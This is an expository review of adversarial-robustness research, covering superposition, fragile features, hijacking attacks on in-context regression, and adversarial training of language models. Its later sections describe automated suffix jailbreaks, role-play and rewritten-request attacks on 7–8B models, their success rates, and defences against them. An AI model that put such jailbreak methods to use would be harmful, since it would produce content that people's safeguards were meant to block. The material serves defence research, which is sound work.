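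Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, used results on the tangent kernel to argue that, with the same training settings, a wider network's loss changes more steeply with its input. They also measured the share of CIFAR-10 images on which an attack could not change an adversarially trained network's answer, right or wrong. This share fell steadily as they widened the network, while clean accuracy rose. Robust accuracy was slightly higher at five times the basic width than at ten times.

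To remedy this, they put more weight on stability when training wider networks, which improved robustness in their tests. Width had almost no effect in the experiments by Vardi and colleagues, but this is not a contradiction, because those networks had only two layers and no adversarial training.

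## More features than dimensions: from a linear bottleneck to vision transformers

The robust two-layer networks in the clustered examples had one unit for each cluster. Many deep networks have too few dimensions to give each feature its own. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 scores 1,000 classes from 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 words and word pieces from 4,096 numbers. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must use directions that are not all perpendicular. Researchers call this superposition, and some think it is a major reason small perturbations fool deep networks.

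### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents three features by directions 120° apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each direction has an inner product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others. If the features have values x₁, x₂ and x₃, the layer holds h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃. Reading the first feature back gives

v₁·h = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

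The last two terms are interference. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and max(0, ·) turns them into the correct values 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features both equal 1, their readouts are only 0.5 each. Superposition therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

An attacker can activate many features slightly. With an L2 budget of ε, the best attack on the first readout moves the features along (1, −0.5, −0.5) and shifts the readout by 1.22ε. If the feature directions were perpendicular, the shift would be ε. If n features are spread evenly over m dimensions, the shift is ε√(n/m), or about 2.2ε for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

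*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) first tested this link to adversarial examples. The researchers trained small networks to pass sparse features through a narrow layer and reconstruct them, then attacked the networks with perturbations a tenth as long as an average input. Gradient attacks worked poorly because the output units were at zero most of the time, so the researchers used a formula to find the best attack on each feature and kept the most harmful one. As the features became sparser and superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled and closely followed the number of features per dimension. The factor √(n/m) suggests the same pattern if one measures harm by squared error.

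More training data would not remove this weakness, because superposition is the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, by contrast, more examples make a classifier robust. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because good explanations that did not involve it already existed.

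### A task with a known right answer

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a classification task in which they could check every attack exactly. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, most of them are zero, and they form k groups, one for each class. The correct class is the group with the largest sum. The network has two linear layers:

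h = Wₑx and z = W_d h

The encoder Wₑ compresses the input to a vector h of m numbers, where m is smaller than the number of classes k. The decoder W_d turns h into one score per class. Each row of W_d is a class vector w_c, and the score of class c is w_c·h. The trained networks were more than 95% accurate.

An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct answer, which was recomputed from the perturbed input. This rules out an objection that can be made to Tsipras and colleagues' example, that the attacked input really looks like a member of the other class.

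To push an input from class s to class t, the attacker has to raise z_t − z_s, which equals (w_t − w_s)·h. A perturbation r moves h by Wₑr, so it raises this difference by

r · Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

As with a single linear layer, the best perturbation under an L2 budget is parallel to the vector it multiplies, so r is proportional to Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s). Each input coordinate changes in proportion to the inner product of its encoder direction with w_t − w_s. In the trained networks, the encoder directions for a class's input coordinates roughly matched that class's vector. An attack therefore also changes the input coordinates of a third class if that class's vector is not orthogonal to w_t − w_s.

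For example, suppose there is one input per class and the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71) are used for both encoding and decoding. The input (0.5, 0.6, 0) belongs to class 2, and the network classifies it correctly. The best attack towards class 1 is proportional to (1, −1, 1.41). Adding (0.03, −0.03, 0.04) gives (0.53, 0.57, 0.04), which still belongs to class 2, but the scores of the first two classes are now 0.56 and 0.54, so the network outputs class 1. Without the change to the third input, the scores would be 0.53 and 0.57, and the network would still classify the input correctly.

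If the third vector were (0.71, 0.71), its inner product with w₁ − w₂ would be zero and the attack would not change the third input. Both sets of vectors span the same plane, so the attack is determined by how the vectors are arranged rather than by the number of dimensions.

Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with the perturbations that PGD found, training five networks of each size:

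| Classes | Dimensions | Cosine between PGD and formula | Cosine between random direction and formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

The match is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because it would also occur without superposition. The gradient of a linear network's loss is a weighted mixture of these vectors, one for each competing class, so PGD will follow the formula closely whenever one class dominates the mixture. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, also notes that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability. Two attacks that do not compute gradients also aligned with the formula, though less closely. With 90 classes, their cosine similarities were 0.79 and 0.55.

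The experiments on width are more convincing. When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular class vectors, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Such a network can compare the sums correctly, so any perturbation that changes its answer also changes the correct answer. Narrower networks were much easier to fool. At a budget of 0.2, robust accuracy was 11.1% with 8 classes in two dimensions but 87.2% with 10 classes in five dimensions, so the number of classes cannot explain the difference.

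### When attacks transfer between networks

Rotating all of a network's encoder directions and class vectors together leaves their inner products unchanged, so two networks that differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. Whether separately trained networks end up with the same arrangement depends on the data. Stevinson and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three kinds of data and tried attacks between all 45 pairs:

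- When the inputs were independent, the arrangement varied from network to network, and 5% of attacks transferred.
- When classes came in pairs that were active together, training made the vectors in each pair perpendicular and left the rest free. Here 33% transferred.
- When the classes formed a ring and neighbours tended to be active together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

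This is another possible reason that attacks transfer between networks. It also makes the testable prediction that attacks should transfer poorly between equally accurate networks that arrange their features differently.

### Vision transformers with a narrow layer

To test the account on images, Stevinson and colleagues trained 12-layer vision transformers from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 200 classes. They used a ResNet-50 for STL-10, which has too few labelled images to train a transformer from scratch. They inserted a linear bottleneck before the final layer, with 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 or 1 times as many dimensions as classes, and trained five networks of each kind.

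For each successful attack, they calculated, to first order, how much the perturbation raised each class's score. They compared these numbers with the inner products w_c·(w_t − w_s), which depend only on the final layer. They left out the original class and the class the attack reached, because the two quantities automatically agree for those classes. The table gives the average correlation at a perturbation budget of 2/255.

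| Dimensions per class | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

As predicted, the correlation was positive and grew as the bottleneck narrowed. For instance, attacks that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The overlaps between class vectors were similar across random seeds, as the account also predicted. Related classes, such as cats and dogs, had vectors close together. A ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 showed the same trend with accuracy between 94.5% and 97.2% at every width, so a loss of accuracy does not explain the trend.

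However, part of the trend has a simpler explanation. An attack that moves an image from one class to another must move the image's position in the bottleneck at least partly along w_t − w_s. Among random directions that meet this condition, the average cosine with w_t − w_s is 0.64 in two dimensions and 0.26 in ten. A narrow bottleneck therefore raises the correlation even if the attack makes no special use of interference. The CIFAR-100 results are harder to explain this way, because the averages for 20 and 100 dimensions are only about 0.18 and 0.08.

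These correlations describe the pattern of an attack. Whether superposition makes the network easier to fool is a separate question, and on CIFAR-10 the answer seems to be that it hardly does:

| Bottleneck dimensions | Average overlap of class vectors | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with blur, noise and similar | Robust accuracy, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
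| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

As the bottleneck narrows, accuracy on blurred and noisy images falls with clean accuracy, but robust accuracy stays low throughout. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. But the same results are also evidence against interference between class vectors being the main cause. The overlap between these vectors grew fivefold, while robust accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. The narrowest network kept 20% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 15% for the widest. In the two-dimensional synthetic task, by contrast, going from one class per dimension to four cut robust accuracy from 98.7% to 11.1%. Interference in earlier layers could still matter, but the bottleneck experiment did not vary it.

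A bottleneck can also form without being built in. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with no narrow layer on CIFAR-10 and raised the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the network's representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that standard regularisation may create vulnerabilities. The correlation alone is not enough to establish this, however, and Tanay and Griffin found that stronger weight decay made LeNet somewhat harder to fool.

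They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. The synthetic task supports the claim of sufficiency. The network of Vardi and colleagues is fragile even though it has a separate unit for each input, which shows that superposition is not necessary.

### Changing superposition, changing robustness

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) make the stronger claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They returned to networks that reconstruct their input, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and tested whether changing superposition affects robustness and vice versa.

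They first varied superposition by training 30 networks on data of different sparsity. Networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where features settled into opposite pairs. Varying sparsity also changes the data used to measure the attack, but they argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, because sparser inputs leave more output units switched off.

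They then changed the networks' robustness by training them on half clean and half attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks packed fewer features into each dimension, and the average interference between features was about half as large. The networks were also often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension, so the arrangement of features must matter as well as the number.

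Nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition there, not the reverse. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the internal activity of ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with different budgets. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activity from a few directions chosen from a large learned list. With the same number of directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the activity of robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. They say they know of no other change that would have this effect. But another possible explanation is that robust networks ignore fine detail, so their activity varies in fewer ways and is easier to rebuild even if their features overlap just as much.

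They also found that, in the last stage of the network, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many of these directions as clean images did. This fits the idea that attacks work through many interfering features, but any image that produces unusual activity might need more directions to describe it.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained results that conflict with the simple version of the hypothesis. They estimated the effective number of features in a layer from each direction's share p of the sparse autoencoder's total activity, as

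F = exp(−Σ p log p)

Two directions with equal shares count as 2 features, and two with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 count as about 1.4. If superposition caused vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce the feature count F in a layer of fixed width. It cut F by up to 60% in small networks distinguishing ten classes, but on two-class tasks it as much as doubled F. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut F by up to half in the early layers and raised it up to fourfold in the deep ones, and this rise was larger in wider networks.

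Bereska and colleagues conclude that robust networks add features when they have spare capacity and drop them otherwise. Their count depends on how well the autoencoder finds the features, and it does not measure how much the features overlap. A network could therefore gain features and still reduce the worst interference by arranging them better. Even so, the result means we cannot assume that a robust network has less superposition.

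### Features that predict but are fragile

An older explanation attributes the vulnerability to the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function of the input. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation. Images may contain many features that are useful but not robust, like the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' Gaussian example, and training a network only for accuracy doesn't penalize their use.

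In the main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. Most of the new labels look wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images nevertheless classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly. In a harder version, they always replaced each class with the same other class, so a network that relied on the visible content of the images would learn the wrong answers. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify ordinary images.

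Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that some of the effect in the random version comes from faint robust features that the perturbations also add. These could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy. They cannot explain the effect in the harder version, where robust features mislead the new network.

Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a partly robust classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and reported robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255, compared with 3.7% after training on the original images. At 8/255, robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues,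 2023) had interpreted a similar gap as a sign that robust features alone are not enough for robustness. Crawford and colleagues found instead that the network trained on the rebuilt images had gone back to using fragile features.

Some attacks do not use features of the data. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that exploit flaws of one classifier. Crawford and colleagues made such examples by requiring that the perturbation not affect other copies of the network trained from different random starts. Networks trained on these examples, after relabelling, had accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing.

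They then measured how common such flaws are in ordinary PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of successful attacks changed the other copies' output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. At 8/255, the share was 0.2%. Fragile features therefore seem to explain most attacks at the usual budget of 8/255, but not at 1/255.

### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

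Both accounts explain why attacks transfer, either because networks learn the same fragile features or arrange their features in the same way. Both can also explain the relabelling experiment. In the three-class example, the attack raises the input of the target class and lowers that of the original class, so a new network could learn something true from it. Gorton and Lewis give a similar explanation, that attacks activate combinations of useful parts of the network.

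The accounts can even describe the same change. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues that adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features, which leaves fewer features to represent and so less superposition. The dropped features had more interference on average than the retained ones. So if removing fragile features from the data made a network more robust, that would not show which account is right.

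The third input in the three-class example suggests a better test. It helps the attack only because the network has too few dimensions to give it a separate direction, and it does not indicate whether class 1 or class 2 is correct. In a synthetic task, one could isolate this part of each perturbation, test it on other networks, and train a new network on the relabelled results. If it fooled other narrow networks but training on it did not help the new network classify clean data, interference would be the cause. A fragile feature should also fool a wide network that has learned it, and training on it should help the new network classify clean data.

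Another test is to widen the network without changing the data. This should reduce vulnerability if superposition causes it, but not if fragile features do, because they remain just as predictive in a wide network. In Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic task, widening the narrow layer removed the adversarial examples, a result that fragile features in the data cannot explain. Widening the narrow layer in their vision transformer had almost no effect, which supports the fragile-features explanation unless the interference that matters is in earlier layers.

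But widening a layer also changes its capacity. Shi and colleagues note that the synthetic experiment changed the width relative to the number of classes, so it did not compare different amounts of overlap at a fixed width. One could instead fix the class vectors of several vision transformers before training, with the same number of dimensions but different amounts of overlap, and then train the remaining layers on the same images. If the networks were equally accurate on clean images but those with more overlap had clearly lower robust accuracy, fragile features alone could not explain the difference.

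## Small transformers that learn linear regression, and language models

A language model can learn a rule from examples in its input without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. For example, given a few English words with their French translations, it will usually translate the next word. To study this ability, researchers train small transformers on linear regression. Each prompt contains pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_M, y_M) that follow a linear rule y = w·x, followed by a query x whose y the model must predict. The rule w differs from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer it from the examples. An attacker who alters an example therefore attacks the transformer at test time and also poisons the data from which it infers the rule.

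An ordinary attention layer compares the query with every example and uses exponentials to turn the comparisons into weights that add up to one. Linear attention leaves out the exponentials, so only sums and products remain. If x is a single number, one such layer, trained from a suitable starting point, predicts

ŷ = W · x · (x₁y₁ + … + x_My_M) / M

where W is a number fixed by training. If the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 and each training prompt has N examples, W is N/(N + 2), or about 0.95 for 40 examples. The formula is one step of gradient descent on the examples' squared error, starting from a slope of zero.

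### One altered example

Suppose W is 1, the true slope is 2, and the prompt has four examples with inputs 1, −1, 1 and −1 and labels 2, −2, 2 and −2. Every product xᵢyᵢ is 2, so for a query of 1 the model correctly predicts 2. An attacker who wants it to predict 10 needs the four products to add up to 40. If the attacker changes only the first example, the other three add up to 6, so the first product must be 34. The attacker can get this by changing the first label to 34 or the first input to 17. The same method works for any other target.

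Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, proved this for inputs with any number of coordinates. At every stage of training, an attacker can force any prediction by changing only the input or only the label of one example. They call this a hijacking attack.

The theorem does not limit the size of the change, so it does not show that small perturbations are dangerous. With 40 examples instead of four, the altered product in the example would have to be 322. The layer is vulnerable because it cannot detect an outlier and leave it out.

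Ordinary least squares shares only part of this weakness. Changing the label to 34 still gives a slope of 10, but changing the input to 17 gives a slope of 0.14, because an extreme input flattens the line, as in the earlier line-fitting example. No change to a single input here can move the least-squares slope outside the range −0.15 to 2.15.

### Standard transformers on the same task

Anwar and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style transformers, with 2 to 16 layers and ordinary attention, on prompts with 40 examples of 20 coordinates each. They searched for attacks by gradient descent. Altering one input was enough to bring an eight-layer model's prediction close to the target, but attacks on labels generally had to alter several. Some of that resistance may be due to the search missing attacks that exist. Least squares also seemed to resist attacks on a single label, although changing one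 label can make it give any prediction.

Deeper transformers were not consistently more robust. Longer prompts helped when a fixed number of examples were altered but not when a fixed proportion were, as expected from the division by M in the formula.

Two theoretical results suggest that larger models should be safer, but neither covers examples optimised against the particular model. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves that deeper transformers, and those trained on longer prompts, better resist misleading examples drawn from a fixed distribution. In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) derive how large a shift in the distribution of tasks a model can tolerate, and find that it grows with the square root of the size of an attention head. Their experiments on 21 language models support this only qualitatively.

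Attacks calculated from the linear-attention formula also moved the GPT-2-style models' predictions far from the truth, but not to the attacker's target. The one-dimensional example shows how this can happen, since the input of 17 that makes linear attention predict 10 makes least squares predict 0.14. Anwar and colleagues conclude that these transformers do not carry out a single step of gradient descent. The transformers do not seem to carry out least squares either, because their predictions differed more from those of least squares as the attacker's target moved away from the true answer. The difference was much larger for attacks computed on the transformers, which suggests that the transformers have weaknesses that least squares lacks.

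Among transformers that differed only in their random starting weights, attacks transferred well between models with three or six layers but progressively worse between larger models. Since these models were about equally accurate on ordinary prompts, they may have learned different methods for the same task.

Adversarial training worked surprisingly well. Models trained on prompts with three altered examples also resisted attacks that altered seven. A shorter period of adversarial training at the end of ordinary training worked about as well as adversarial training throughout. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean prompts very slightly when the attacks changed inputs and moderately when they changed labels. The single linear layer could not have learned to resist these attacks, because an attacker can force any prediction from it unless W is zero, in which case it ignores the examples.

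### Robustness on new tasks

In *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025) perturbed only the query. They asked whether a transformer adversarially trained on many classification tasks stays robust on a new task that it learns from clean examples. Each training task has one strong feature and many weak ones, as in Tsipras and colleagues' example, but the strong feature differs between tasks.

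Ordinary training provably makes a single linear-attention layer weight all features equally. Adversarial training at a moderate budget makes it weight each feature roughly by how strongly the examples link it to the label. Suppose 10 features lean towards the correct class by 1 on average, 90 lean towards it by 0.1, and the attacker can change each by 0.2. With equal weights, the average score is 19 and the attack removes 20. With the adversarially trained weights, the average score is 10.9 and the attack removes 3.8. In an experiment with these numbers, robust accuracy was 0% after ordinary training and 95% after adversarial training.

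At a large enough budget, however, the best weights for the layer are all zero, so it gives the same output for every input. Finding the feature with the largest absolute value and answering with its sign is still a robust rule for the training tasks, but the single layer cannot represent it.

More layers remove some of these limits. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied classes drawn from Gaussian distributions that are rotated at random for each task. The most robust classifier gives a direction with mean μ and variance λ the weight

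μ / (λ + τ)

where τ is zero without an attack and grows with the budget. A linear transformer can approximate these weights if it has at least as many layers as there are distinct variances among the directions that carry the signal. Adversarial training across tasks then approaches the lowest possible robust error on new tasks, as the numbers of tasks and examples grow. If there are two or more such variances, ordinary training falls short of it even with unlimited data, because it learns the weights for τ = 0.

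Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on pairs of image classes absent from training. As with linear attention, adversarial training made the models more robust but less accurate on clean images. On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs of objects, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4% and clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8% and clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%.

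### Short suffixes against long ones

Researchers have also used in-context regression to predict how to defend language models. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. In some jailbreaks, an automated search finds a string of tokens (words or word pieces) to append to the request as a suffix. Developers can train a model to refuse such prompts, but they have to search for new suffixes throughout training, and longer suffixes take more computation. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) examines how long the suffixes used in training need to be.

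In their regression model, a prompt has N clean examples followed by M further examples, whose inputs an attacker can each move by an L2 distance of up to ε. The model is a single linear-attention layer with a particular kind of starting weights, trained with infinitesimal gradient steps. Because the worst-case loss is hard to minimise, the analysis minimises an upper bound on it. Fu and colleagues also assume that ε grows as the square root of the number of coordinates d, and that the suffix is at most a constant multiple of N. The error under attack is then at most of the order of

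d + d²/N + N² · M_test² / M_train⁴

where M_train and M_test are the suffix lengths in training and in the attack. For a fixed N, the last term stays the same if M_train grows as the square root of M_test. Protection against suffixes four times as long would require training suffixes only twice as long.

The square root comes from the way adversarial training shrinks W. If the coordinates are independent with variance 1 and the prompts are long, their solution for W is approximately

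W = 1 / (1 + ε²d·s²)

where s is the share of hostile examples in the training prompts. An attack shifts the prediction in proportion to W times the share of hostile examples in the attacked prompt. Once s is large enough, doubling it cuts W to about a quarter, which offsets a fourfold increase in the hostile share at test time.

But W also multiplies predictions on clean prompts. With d = 20 and ε² = 20, a training share of 10% gives W = 0.2 and a share of 20% gives W = 0.06, so the model resists the attack by predicting values close to zero regardless of the examples in the prompt.

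The bound is too loose to distinguish this from a useful defence. With these coordinates, its full version never falls below 2d, while a model that always answers zero has an error of only d/2. The bound also contains a factor of N², so if the clean part of the prompt grows in proportion to the attacker's suffix, the training suffix must grow in the same proportion to keep the last term constant. It can then no longer grow more slowly than the attacker's suffix.

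### Tests on language models

Fu and colleagues tested the prediction on five language models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They trained each with suffixes of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens and attacked it with suffixes of eight lengths from 5 to 120 tokens. They counted an attack on a request as a success if any of ten responses was harmful.

Training with short suffixes did protect against long ones. With 20-token suffixes, it reduced attack success by at least 30% in every experiment, even against suffixes of 120 tokens. For the model Vicuna-7B, this training took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50-token suffixes.

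Fu and colleagues tested the square-root law by correlating the attack success rate with √M_test / M_train. With the attack used in training, the correlation was above 0.7 for all five models. With four other suffix attacks, it was significant for only some models, partly because training had reduced the success rates of two of these attacks almost to zero.

These correlations do not establish a square-root relationship. Over the 48 combinations of lengths, √M_test / M_train correlates at 0.96 with M_test / M_train and at 0.83 with 1/M_train, which does not depend on the attack's length. Any tendency for longer training suffixes to give better protection would therefore produce a high correlation.

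The figures for two of the models suggest that the attack's length mattered little. As the attack grows from 5 to 120 tokens, the predicted ratio rises almost fivefold, but the success rate rose only from 8% to 11% for Mistral-7B trained with 20-token suffixes, and fell from 5% to 1% for Llama-3-8B.

### What regression leaves out

A simpler explanation is that a language model can learn to refuse harmful requests whatever suffix follows them, so its defence need not weaken as the suffix gets longer. Whether to refuse depends on the request, which is still in the prompt before the suffix. In regression, by contrast, the right answer depends on the examples, so a model that ignores them cannot do the task.

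Results from attacks without suffixes support this explanation. A role-play prompt succeeded on 76% of requests to Vicuna before adversarial training and on none after training with 20-token suffixes. When another language model rewrote the requests, the same training reduced success only from 84% to 42%, and training with 50-token suffixes reduced it only to 55%. The training seems to have strengthened refusal in general, though less so for rewritten requests.

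The models also remained useful. A language model judge preferred their answers to those of an older OpenAI model about half the time or more. This suggests that they did not become robust the way the linear layer does, by responding less to everything in the prompt. One reason for the difference is that seven-eighths of each training batch consisted of ordinary instructions, which have no counterpart in the regression model.

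The theory has trouble with nonlinear attention even on tasks that don't involve language. GPT-2-style transformers, which use nonlinear attention, became robust to altered inputs on the same kind of regression task with almost no loss of accuracy, so they must have done something other than shrink W. The theory led Fu and colleagues to a useful experiment but explains little of the result.

Discrete tokens may be a smaller obstacle. Fu and colleagues point out that if each token is represented by a list of zeros with a single 1, replacing one token with another moves the input a distance of √2, which resembles a perturbation with a budget. Training on continuous perturbations also protects against discrete attacks. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) perturbed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that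 a language model converts its tokens into, during training. This cut the success rate of a suffix attack on Vicuna from 84.6% to 12.6%, even though the training included no hostile suffixes.

Fu and Wang also used regression theory to design an improvement. Their bound suggests that a model is more robust if its embedding matrix stretches different directions by similar amounts, so they added a penalty on uneven stretching. The results on six language models were mixed. On Llama-2-7B, the success rate of the same attack fell from 23.6% to 15.6%, with little change in the quality of ordinary answers. On Vicuna, all six attacks they tried succeeded more often with the penalty, but a judge preferred the model's ordinary answers to the older model's 65% of the time, up from 37%. On Llama-3.1-8B, that share fell from 46% to 30%.

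The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because Fu and Wang also reduced the weight on the adversarial part of the loss from 0.5 to 0.1. That change alone could explain why Vicuna became more useful and less robust. When they varied the penalty's strength fivefold on two of the models, neither robustness nor usefulness showed a consistent trend.
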